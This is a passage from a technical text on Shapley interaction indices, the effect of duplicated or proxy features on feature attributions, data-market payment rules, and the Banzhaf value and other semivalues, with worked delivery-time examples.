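Dhamdhere and colleagues keep all four axioms and add the interaction distribution axiom. In a game whose only dividend belongs to a group $T$, it gives zero to every smaller group inside $T$, unless that group has the maximum size $k$. The only index that satisfies the five axioms is the Shapley-Taylor index:

$$I^{k}_S=\begin{cases}\Delta_S v(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_S v(T) & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

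The uniqueness proof follows Shapley's method of treating one unanimity game at a time. For the unanimity game on $T$, the dummy axiom assigns zero to any group with a member outside $T$. If $T$ has fewer than $k$ members, the new axiom assigns zero to the smaller groups inside it, so efficiency assigns the full value of 1 to $T$. If $T$ has $k$ or more members, only the groups of size $k$ inside it can have nonzero values, and they share the 1 equally by symmetry.

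In the four-feature game, each feature therefore receives 0 and each of the six pairs receives 1/6. Averaging over orders of arrival gives the same answer, because in every order the last two features to arrive complete the group and receive the 1 as a pair, and each pair is equally likely to come last.

The index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its derivatives at a starting point and puts the rest into a remainder. At order 2, the starting point is the empty coalition, so each feature's number is what it produces alone, and the remainder goes to the pairs. The single-feature numbers are easy to understand but ignore what a feature does in combination with others. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the axiom favours the largest groups at the expense of the smaller ones.

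### Choosing the best fit

Tsai and colleagues start from the weighted regression that Lundberg and Lee had used to connect Shapley values to LIME, in which the Shapley values are the coefficients of the best-fitting additive formula. Adding terms for larger groups gives a more flexible formula, whose coefficients $E_T$ minimise

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}E_T\Bigr)^2.$$

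Different weights $\mu$ give different indices. Within this class, symmetry requires the weights to depend only on coalition size, and efficiency requires infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only the weights from Lundberg and Lee's regression. The resulting index is Faith-Shap. In terms of the dividends $d(T)$, it is

$$E_S=d(S)+(-1)^{k-|S|}\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{T\supset S\\ |T|>k}}\frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\,d(T).$$

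In the four-feature game, the only nonzero dividend is $d(N)=1$. Each pair receives $\frac12\cdot\frac35=\frac3{10}$ and each feature receives $-\frac23\cdot\frac3{10}=-\frac15$. The values for the six pairs and four features sum to 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.

Tsai and colleagues regard recursion and interaction distribution as less natural than the original axioms. But best fit is also an additional requirement, and a strong one, because it assumes that an explanation should predict the value of every coalition, including ones the reader may never think about.

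### Four answers for one game

| Index | Condition beyond linearity, symmetry and dummy | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Recursion, with Shapley values for single features | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley values | Efficiency and a match with the Shapley interaction index for pairs | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Efficiency and interaction distribution | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
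| Faith-Shap | Efficiency and best fit | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

The pair values differ because the indices weight the same derivatives differently. For any game with four features, the total weight on coalitions of each size is as follows.

| Index | Neither other feature present | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
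| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

In the example, two features interact only when both others are present, so each pair's number is the weight in the last column.

An efficient index also predicts the value of every coalition as the sum of its values for all the groups inside that coalition. The next table compares these predictions with the game's actual values. The error is the sum of squared differences, weighted as in Faith-Shap.

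| | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Shapley values only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 |
| n-Shapley | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.14 |

Faith-Shap has the smallest error by construction, but n-Shapley values come close. Both assign negative values to single features, although no feature ever lowers $v$. These negative values offset the positive pair terms, which alone would predict too high a value for coalitions of two and three. Someone who reads only the single-feature values would wrongly conclude that rain makes a late delivery less likely.

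Dhamdhere and colleagues raised this problem before Faith-Shap existed. In their example, each of three features adds 1 and all three together add a further $c$. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. Correcting the Shapley values for interactions, as n-Shapley values do, gives each feature $1-c/6$ and each pair $c/2$, so the features' values become negative once $c$ exceeds 6. (The paper states $1-c/3$, but its definition gives $1-c/6$.) Faith-Shap gives the same numbers as n-Shapley values in this game, so the objection applies to it too.

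The indices disagree even more sharply on the three-feature majority game. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, so the game appears to consist entirely of interactions. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, so it appears to have none. Both sets of values satisfy the four extended axioms. The second fits the coalition values better, with an error of 0.22 against 0.44, but does not show that one feature alone achieves nothing.

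### Interaction order and additive models

A generalized additive model is a sum of functions that each use only a few features. If each function uses one feature, an analyst can plot the whole model as a set of curves. Functions of two features add pairwise interactions, and a model of order $k$ allows functions of up to $k$ features.

Bordt and von Luxburg connect these models to explanations of the same order. At full order, when $k$ equals the number of features, the n-Shapley values are the dividends of the game. As the input varies, each dividend is a function of the features in its group, provided that a coalition's value depends only on the values of the features present. These functions sum to the model, so the explanation is an exact additive representation of it.

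The four-feature game shows how the numbers change on the way to full order.

| Order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row describes the game as it was defined. The number for a pair goes from 1/3 to −1/6 to 0, so even its sign means little unless the reader knows the order of the explanation.

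A lower order is enough when no function in the model uses more than $k$ features. In that case, n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $k$ all agree and recover the model's functions. This holds when the analyst fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. With conditional expectations, it also requires independent features.

At order 1, the result means that ordinary Shapley values can describe curved relationships perfectly if there are no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model trained on census-based travel data. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve. When a model has interactions, the points in the same kind of plot scatter, because two inputs with the same value for one feature can differ in the others. In a classifier with ten features, the scatter shrank as the order rose from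 1 to 2 to 4, and at order 10 each feature's number depended only on its own value.

The functions recovered at full order still depend on the value function. The delivery model is $10+4A+2B+6AB$ when the baseline is a dry, quiet trip. With a wet rush hour as the baseline, the same model becomes

$$22-10(1-A)-8(1-B)+6(1-A)(1-B).$$

Both formulas give the same estimate for every trip but assign different effects to rain. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing a model as such a sum corresponds to a value function, and vice versa. Raising the order therefore removes the disagreement between indices, but the analyst must still choose a value function.

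### Comparisons on constructed and real games

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game with 11 people. A team of two or more is worth its size minus a penalty $p$ for each pair of members, and one person alone is worth nothing. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$.

| Index, order 2 | Person, $p=0.1$ | Pair, $p=0.1$ | Person, $p=0.2$ | Pair, $p=0.2$ |
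|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The comparison leaves out n-Shapley values, which would give each person 0.5 in both versions and each pair the same number as the Shapley interaction index. Faith-Shap comes closest to the expected answer, but this game favors it, because a formula with single and pair terms describes every coalition exactly except the 11 with one person. Faith-Shap fits such a formula to all 2,048 coalitions, so those exceptions barely affect it. Shapley-Taylor takes its single-person numbers from exactly those 11 coalitions, so its zeros are correct for someone who wants to know what a person can do alone.

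Their second experiment measures how much computation each method needs on two models. One was a language model that rated film reviews, tested on 50 reviews of 15 words each. The other used 17 features to make predictions from a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Tsai and colleagues calculated the exact pair interactions from all the coalitions, then counted the model evaluations each method needed to bring the average squared error below 0.001.

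| Index | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

These differences may come more from the estimation methods than from the indices. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by regression, with a penalty that favours explanations with few non-zero terms, and they estimated the other two indices by sampling random orders. The shapiq package now includes a regression method for the Shapley interaction index too.

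The film reviews also show what a reader can learn from pair terms. In a review whose author "never forgot" a film, each of the two words alone counted against a positive rating, but their interaction was +0.818. Single-word attributions would have to split that positive effect between the two words.

Muschalik and colleagues provide a much larger collection of test cases, with 100 benchmark games from 11 machine-learning applications, including explaining predictions, selecting features and valuing training data. Different settings produce 2,042 configurations with precomputed results. For games with up to 16 players, the collection stores the value of every coalition, up to 65,536 per game, so researchers can compare estimates with exact answers.

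In Muschalik and colleagues' test of how well explanations fit these games, adding pair terms to the Shapley values greatly improved the fit. Faith-Shap's fit necessarily improved with every further order, because Faith-Shap optimises the measure used in the test. The fit of n-Shapley and Shapley-Taylor does not necessarily improve at each step. When interactions among many features dominate a game, all the indices need a high order to fit it well. Muschalik and colleagues nevertheless recommend n-Shapley values as the default, because these stay consistent with the Shapley interaction index.

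They also found that no estimation method was best in every application. Regression methods did best at explaining single predictions, while methods that group coalitions by size did best at valuing training data, where a larger coalition means more data and usually a better model. An advantage like the one in the film-review test may therefore not carry over to another application. *HyperSHAP* (2025) has since built on the package to compute interactions among hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model is trained, rather than among features.

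### The cost of more terms

Higher-order interactions quickly become difficult to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only effect is a single interaction among a chosen number of features. They varied the number of samples used to estimate each coalition's value from 100 to 1,000,000. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-feature interaction but not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the explanations showed lower-order effects that did not exist.

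The number of terms also quickly becomes too large for a reader to manage. With 20 features, an explanation has 20 terms at order 1, 210 at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3. Terms for larger groups are also harder to interpret. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, interpret a pair's interaction by its sign, which is positive for features that complement each other and negative for redundant ones, but they find no comparably clear interpretation for larger groups. They use pair terms partly to reduce computation, since assuming that larger interactions are zero leaves fewer unknowns and lets them approximate ordinary Shapley values with fewer model evaluations.

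Most of the gain in fit often comes at order 2, so an analyst who suspects interactions can reasonably stop at pairs. But fit measures how well the terms reproduce coalition values, not how well people understand them. Muschalik and colleagues warn that many interaction terms could overload users and lead them to misinterpret a model, and they suggest that wider use may require evaluation with people. A model with high-order interactions is not necessarily hard to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high orders in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case according to the most similar training examples. Showing those examples can explain the prediction.

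Analysts often shorten an explanation by displaying only its largest terms. Efficiency holds only for the full list, so if they show 10 of the 210 terms for a 20-feature model, the displayed numbers will generally not add up to the prediction minus the base value. Leaving out small terms can also mislead when positive and negative terms offset each other. In the four-feature game, a chart of the six largest Faith-Shap terms would show six pairs worth 0.3 each, which add up to 1.8 even though the game is worth 1.

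## Symmetry and duplicated features

The Shapley value and the interaction indices are all defined for a fixed list of features, and the axioms don't specify how to choose that list. Data sets often record the same fact more than once. Suppose the delivery company records rush hour from both the clock (feature B) and a dispatcher's flag (feature C), and the two always agree. Symmetry requires equal attributions for B and C if they contribute equally to $v$. Even though they carry the same information, whether they contribute equally depends on the value function and sometimes on how the model uses the two features.

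### Two records of one fact

The four formulas below give the same estimate for every real trip. The attributions are for a wet rush hour and use the baseline rule, with a baseline value of 0 for all three features. Here $M$ is the larger of $B$ and $C$.

| Model | Rain (A) | Clock (B) | Flag (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10+4A+2B+6AB$ | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| $10+4A+2B+6AC$ | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| $10+4A+2B+6ABC$ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
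| $10+4A+2M+6AM$ | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The first model ignores the flag, so the flag is a dummy and receives zero, while rain and the clock keep their original 7 and 5. Marginal expectations also give zero to a copy that the model does not read. The second and third models read both records but use them differently, so symmetry does not apply. B and C are interchangeable only in the fourth model. The company cannot tell the four models apart by their estimates, because the estimates differ only on trips where the clock and the flag disagree, and no such trip occurs. The baseline rule still evaluates the model on these impossible trips whenever it switches off one record and leaves the other on.

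Conditional expectations avoid impossible trips. Either record reveals the other, so

$$v(B)=v(C)=v(BC),\qquad v(AB)=v(AC)=v(ABC),$$

and all four formulas define the same game. Symmetry then requires equal attributions for the clock and the flag, even in the model that ignores the flag.

### How a copy changes the shares

Kumar and colleagues give formulas for the case where these equalities hold. One can derive them by listing the six orders in which the three features can be added and noting that whichever duplicate is added second contributes nothing.

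| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $v(A)$ | $v(AB)-v(A)$ | 0 |
| A, C, B | $v(A)$ | 0 | $v(AB)-v(A)$ |
| B, A, C | $v(AB)-v(B)$ | $v(B)$ | 0 |
| B, C, A | $v(AB)-v(B)$ | $v(B)$ | 0 |
| C, A, B | $v(AB)-v(B)$ | 0 | $v(B)$ |
| C, B, A | $v(AB)-v(B)$ | 0 | $v(B)$ |

Averaging each column gives

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13 v(A)+\tfrac23\,[v(AB)-v(B)],\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13 v(B)+\tfrac16\,[v(AB)-v(A)].$$

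Without the copy of the rush-hour feature, each of these contributions has weight 1/2. With the copy, rain comes before both rush-hour features in only a third of the orders, so its attribution depends more on what it adds once rush hour is known.

The effect of adding C on the totals depends on how A and B interact. A and B each received 6 in three delivery models from the discussion of efficiency, but adding C has a different effect in each model.

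| Game | $v(A)$, $v(B)$, $v(AB)$ | A, B and C after copying | Total for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 6 | 6, 6, 12 | 6, 3, 3 | 6 |
| Either enough | 12, 12, 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 8 |
| Both needed | 0, 0, 12 | 8, 2, 2 | 4 |

In the additive game, the two copies of B split the 6 that B had received. When either feature is enough, the copies together gain 2 from A, and when both are needed, they lose 2 to A. Their total changes by $-d(AB)/6$, where $d(AB)$ is the joint dividend of A and B. Duplication can therefore move credit to or from a feature that was not copied, as well as dividing the credit of the one that was.

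More copies strengthen the effect. With $m$ records of rush hour, rain comes before all of them in one order out of every $m+1$, so the records together receive

$$\frac{m}{m+1}\,v(B)+\frac{1}{m+1}\,[v(AB)-v(A)].$$

As $m$ grows, this total approaches $v(B)$. The copies together receive almost all of the 12 when either feature alone is enough, and almost nothing when both are needed.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that a player in a submodular game of any size never loses by splitting into two identical players. A game is submodular if a player's contribution never grows as the coalition grows, as when features overlap. In their example, a player adds 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to one other player and 1 to both others. The Shapley value weights these equally and gives the player 2. After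 one copy the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the player and the copy together receive 7/3. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, leaves the total at 2. Reversing the sign of every value in the proof shows that if contributions never shrink as coalitions grow, copying never raises the total.

All these divisions satisfy the Shapley axioms, because the axioms only relate games with the same players. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this by replacing a model $f(A,B,C)$ with $f'(A,B)=f(A,B,B)$, which gives the same prediction for every real case. The Shapley values are 6 and 6 with two features listed and 8, 2 and 2 with three, and the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer either list.

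### Rankings

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) show in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* how duplicating a feature can reverse a ranking. In their example, the outcome is 1 when $f_1$ is 1 and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A coalition's value is its mutual information with the outcome, which measures how much knowing the coalition's features reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

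| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After adding three copies of $f_1$ | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The most important feature now ranks below the other two. Most of the drop comes from splitting credit among the four versions of $f_1$, which still receive about 0.59 in total. The rest of the lost credit has gone to $f_2$ and $f_3$. Catav and colleagues describe a scientist who suspects that one biological mechanism causes a disease and therefore measures many proteins related to it. Each of these proteins then ranks lower because the scientist suspected the mechanism and measured more of them.

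### Audits with a proxy

The same problem affects a fairness audit. Suppose B is a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, and C is a postcode that perfectly predicts it. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of one model would produce different attributions if only one counted the postcode as a player. Including the postcode lowers the sensitive feature's attribution from 6 to 3 in the additive game, and to 2 when both A and B are needed. A company that wanted a lower figure could add more proxies. If ten features carried the same information, each would receive only 0.6 in the additive game.

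An auditor can add up the attributions of the sensitive feature and its known proxies, but this corrects only for the splitting. The total is still 8 or 4 in the other two games. Treating the copies as a group from the start, as Owen values do, keeps the total at 6 if the auditor knows which features belong together. The baseline rule gives the postcode the full 6 if the model uses only the postcode.

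Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use causal knowledge and allow only orders in which a cause precedes its effects. They say that if B causes its copy C, C will receive zero and A and B will have the same attributions as without it. C does receive zero, but the attributions of A and B can change if the permitted orders have equal weight. A comes first in only one of the three orders that put B before C, so in the "both needed" game A, B and C receive 8, 4 and 0 instead of 6, 6 and 0.

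*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an axiom for imperfect proxies, which requires the attributions of two features to converge as the features become indistinguishable. It claims that exact Shapley explanations violate this axiom in general, but also states that SHAP inherits all its stability properties from the value function. A small example shows how much the choice of value function matters. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores a second feature, $x_2$. Both are standard normal variables with correlation $\alpha$, and both equal 1 in the case to explain. With conditional expectations, their attributions are $1-\alpha/2$ and $\alpha/2$, which are 0.55 and 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9 and approach 0.5 each as the correlation approaches 1. With marginal expectations, they are 1 and 0 at every correlation. The axiom therefore fails in this example only under marginal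 expectations.

### How finely to cut text and images

For text and images, the analyst has to create the features by cutting the input into pieces. Suppose a model estimates delays from drivers' notes, and one note mentions heavy rain once and rush hour twice. If either mention of rush hour is enough for the model, the second is a copy. But if the analyst cuts a single mention of "rush hour" into two words, and neither has any effect without the other, the words are complements. When features are added one at a time, a copied feature takes effect as soon as one copy is present, while a divided feature needs all its pieces. Copying and dividing a feature therefore move credit in opposite directions.

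| Game | One feature | Two copies | Two necessary pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Either enough | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Both needed | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The figures are the totals for everything in the note about rush hour. Dividing an image into patches raises the same issue. Two neighbouring patches of the same texture may act as copies, while two halves of a road sign may be useful only together. The attributions for an object's patches therefore need not add up to the attribution the object would receive as a single feature. A comparison between words and sentences, or between coarse and fine patches, depends partly on how the input is divided.

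### An importance score that ignores copies

Catav and colleagues replace the Shapley axioms with three others meant for scientists, who use a model to study a disease or some other natural phenomenon, rather than engineers, who want to understand a particular model. Two genes that carry the same information may be equally important to a scientist even if the model uses only one. The new axioms apply to importance across a whole data set, where $v(S)$ measures how well the features in $S$ predict the outcome, and adding a feature to $S$ never lowers $v(S)$.

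- *Marginal contribution.* A feature's importance is at least what it adds to all the other features.
- *Elimination.* Removing other features from the data never raises a feature's importance.
- *Minimalism.* The importance scores are the smallest that satisfy the first two axioms.

The only score that satisfies all three is Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), a feature's largest contribution to any coalition:

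$$I(i)=\max_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)].$$

To prove this, we take any coalition $S$ without $i$ and remove every feature outside $S$ except $i$. By the first axiom, $i$'s importance in the smaller data set is at least what it adds to $S$. By the second, its importance in the full data set is at least as high. This holds for every $S$, so no acceptable score can be below the maximum of these contributions, and minimalism selects that maximum.

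Adding a copy leaves MCI unchanged, because the coalitions without the copy are still available. In the example with three features, $f_1$ scores 0.75 and the others 0.25 each, however often the scientist measures $f_1$. MCI also satisfies symmetry and dummy, but not efficiency or additivity. In the example, the scores sum to 1.25, although the three features together provide only 0.95. When either A or B alone is enough for a value of 12, each scores 12, and adding a copy raises the sum to 36. A and B also score 12 each when both are needed, so MCI cannot distinguish between these games. MCI assumes that features never lower the value, so it cannot directly replace SHAP, where a feature can reduce the prediction.

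Catav and colleagues tested the scores on data from 571 breast cancer patients, using 50 genes to predict which of four subtypes each patient had. For each method, they duplicated the top gene three times and measured how much the ranking changed. For the top three genes, the change was 1.00 for the Shapley value, 0.12 for removing one gene at a time, and 0 for both MCI and scoring each gene by how well it predicts on its own. The Shapley result is the useful one, because MCI ignores exact copies by construction. Scoring genes individually also ranked known cancer genes about as well as MCI did, so these data give little reason to prefer MCI to that simpler method.

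The first axiom is also disputed. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects it because it conflicts with the paper's "blood relation" axiom, which bases importance on causal connections to the outcome. Suppose customers complain when a delivery is late or the food is cold, and lateness is unrelated to food temperature. Among customers who complain, those with hot food are more likely to have had a late delivery. Food temperature therefore helps predict late deliveries and must receive a positive MCI score, although it has no causal connection to them.

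### Contribution and redundancy

Papers increasingly treat contribution and redundancy as separate questions. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the distinction to whole models. If two identical models are worth 1 alone and 1 together, the Shapley value gives each 1/2, even though removing either one would lose nothing. A positive Shapley value therefore does not show that a player is irreplaceable.

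*MinShap* (2026) replaces the Shapley average over feature orders with the minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one order. The paper proves that, under null monotonicity, this minimum identifies exactly the features that are redundant given all the others. Exact copies both score zero. In the "both needed" game without a copy, neither A nor B is redundant, but both score zero because each adds nothing when it comes first. That game must therefore violate null monotonicity.

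*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* makes a similar idea an axiom, under which a feature has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. Two exact copies would then both score zero, and deleting every feature with a zero score would lose the information they share. The paper avoids this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggests that analysts filter out repeated features or choose one to represent each group. It also accepts that how to treat partial overlap depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of price, so a study of unique information may discount both, but someone who wants useful predictors has no reason to.

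### Sellers who copy their data

In a data market, sellers may deliberately duplicate features. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market that sells features to buyers who want better predictions and divides the revenue among the sellers. If two sellers offer identical features, the Shapley value gives each seller half the revenue. If one of them lists the same feature again under another name, that seller receives 2/3 and the other 1/3, although the buyer's predictions are no better.

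They therefore add an axiom, robustness to replication, which requires that a seller receive no more for a feature and its copies than for the feature alone, apart from a small tolerance. They prove that no rule can satisfy both this axiom and efficiency if the sellers are anonymous. In the example, a market that pays out everything for three identical features must, by symmetry, pay 1/3 for each, so a seller who owns two of them receives 2/3.

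Agarwal and colleagues give up efficiency. Their rule multiplies each Shapley value by

$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how similar two features are. Their theorem uses $\lambda=\ln 2$, so each identical feature halves the payment. The two sellers start with 1/4 each, which leaves half the revenue unpaid. If one of them makes a copy, each of the three listings receives 1/12, so the copier's total falls from 1/4 to 1/6. But the honest seller's payment falls even further, from 1/4 to 1/12.

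Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object that this leaves the market open to sellers who will accept a loss to hurt a rival. The penalty also reduces payments for features that are naturally correlated. They want copying to leave the copier's revenue exactly the same, and they achieve this by replacing conditional expectations with marginal ones. In their market, a copy is the original data plus some random noise. A linear regression gives such a copy a weight of zero because the original predicts better, so the copy earns nothing and the other payments stay the same, as with the delivery model that ignores the flag. This result depends on the noise, because a regression cannot distinguish an exact copy from the original. Marginal expectations also still risk unrealistic inputs when features are strongly correlated.

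*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) instead changes the cooperative game by using new value functions for a market with several parties. According to Falconer and colleagues, the drawback is that every seller must also have their own prediction problem.

### When splitting is right

Splitting credit between duplicated features is easier to defend when they belong to different people. If two sellers independently collected the same data, splitting the payment equally is reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues point out that paying each seller only for what the buyer would lose without that seller's data would give both nothing, even if the data were very valuable.

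The shifts in credit also make sense when the claimants are separate parties. Suppose a buyer needs weather data from A and traffic data from either B or C. If C enters the market, B becomes easier to replace, but the buyer still needs A. Giving A 8 and B and C 2 each reflects this better than leaving A at 6. If either kind of data is enough on its own, C is just one more independent source, and giving each seller 4 treats all three alike.

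This defence does not apply when a company stores rush hour in two columns. The second column has no owner and does not compete with the first, so it gives no reason to change rain's attribution. But this case and the one the defence covers can produce the same game, and a rule that depends only on $v$ must then give the same attributions in both. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the clock and the flag are two features or one before calculating any attributions.

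## Banzhaf, semivalue and Owen alternatives

An analyst who keeps the clock and the flag as separate features can still divide the credit by a different rule, but that rule will violate at least one of the Shapley axioms. The Banzhaf value and all other semivalues other than the Shapley value violate efficiency, while the Owen value satisfies it but meets only a weaker form of symmetry.

### Weber's classification

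In *Probabilistic values for games* (2009), the online edition of a 1988 chapter, Weber traces what each Shapley axiom contributes. He considers efficiency natural for dividing wealth fairly but sees no reason why players' separate assessments of their own prospects should add up to the total. Gevaert and Saeys set out his results step by step.

1. Under linearity alone, a player's value is a weighted sum of the values of all coalitions, with any weights.
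2. The dummy axiom turns this into a weighted sum of the player's own marginal contributions. Weber uses a stronger form of the axiom, in which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount. The weights must then sum to 1.
3. Monotonicity, in the same form as in Weber's theorem on random-order values, rules out negative weights.

A probabilistic value is a player's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition of the other players. Requiring a probabilistic value to satisfy symmetry gives the semivalues, whose weights depend only on coalition size. Requiring efficiency instead gives the random-order values, and requiring both gives only the Shapley value.

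The delivery model shows how the two branches meet. If $p$ and $q$ are the weights on what rain and rush hour each contribute alone, their values are

$$4p+10(1-p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q+8(1-q).$$

Any $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1 give a probabilistic value. Symmetry requires $p=q$, and efficiency requires $p+q=1$ because the two values add up to $18-6(p+q)$ and must total 12. Both conditions hold only at $p=q=1/2$, which gives the Shapley value.

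The stronger dummy axiom matters only without efficiency. A rule that gives each feature half its Shapley value is linear and symmetric, and it gives nothing to a feature that contributes nothing. But it gives 3 minutes to a feature that always adds 6, which violates the dummy axiom. Efficiency would exclude this rule anyway.

### Semivalues as random coalitions

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, describe every semivalue that works for any number of players. Each corresponds to a probability distribution $\xi$ on the numbers from 0 to 1. To calculate a feature's value, draw a number $t$ from this distribution, include each of the other features independently with probability $t$, and record what the feature adds. Its value is the average over many such draws. With $n$ features, a particular coalition of size $s$ therefore has the weight

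$$p_s=\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,d\xi(t).$$

A semivalue averages what a feature adds to random coalitions, where each other feature joins independently with probability $t$. Semivalues differ in how they choose $t$. A feature receives what it adds alone if $t$ is always 0, and what the prediction would lose without it if $t$ is always 1. The Banzhaf value fixes $t$ at 1/2. The Shapley value makes every $t$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and Dubey and colleagues note that it is the only efficient semivalue.

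### The Banzhaf value and merging

The Banzhaf value weights all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other features equally:

$$\beta_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

With two features, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value. With many features, it puts most of its weight on medium-sized coalitions, because most coalitions are medium-sized. For 101 features, coalitions of 40 to 60 other features get about 96% of the weight, compared with 21% under the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value then gives very little weight to what a feature contributes alone or when added to all the others.

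The formula comes from the study of voting, where a coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. A voter's Banzhaf value is the probability of having the swing vote when every other voter is equally likely to vote either way. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member has the swing vote when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The three values add up to 1.5, since probabilities of this kind need not add up to 1.

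Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, kept three standard semivalue axioms and added one about merging. Suppose players $i$ and $j$ become a single player $[ij]$, who is either wholly present or wholly absent. If $v_{[ij]}$ is the resulting game, the merged player must receive what the two received separately:

$$\phi_{[ij]}(v_{[ij]})=\phi_i(v)+\phi_j(v).$$

Gevaert and Saeys call this axiom 2-efficiency. To see why it determines the formula, take the unanimity game of a coalition with $t$ members. By symmetry, each member receives the same amount, $b_t$. Merging two of them produces a unanimity game with one member fewer, so $b_{t-1}=2b_t$. A single member receives 1 by the dummy axiom, so $b_t=1/2^{t-1}$. Linearity extends this to every game through its dividends:

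$$\beta_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

The Shapley value gives each member $d(T)/|T|$ instead. The two rules split the dividends of single features and pairs identically but diverge as groups grow.

| Members of the group | Shapley share of each | Banzhaf share of each | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
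| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

The Banzhaf value also has a counterpart to Young's theorem. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, proved that the Banzhaf value is the only rule satisfying symmetry, dummy, merging and marginality. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, showed that Lehrer and Nowak did not need the symmetry axiom, because it follows from their other axioms.

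### Banzhaf values for duplicated features

If the clock and the flag both record rush hour, merging them restores the game in which one feature records it, so together they must receive what that feature received. With one such feature, rain and rush hour get 6 each in all three games below, under either rule. The table gives the values for rain, the clock and the flag when the rush-hour feature is duplicated.

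| Game | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 6 | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 | 12 |
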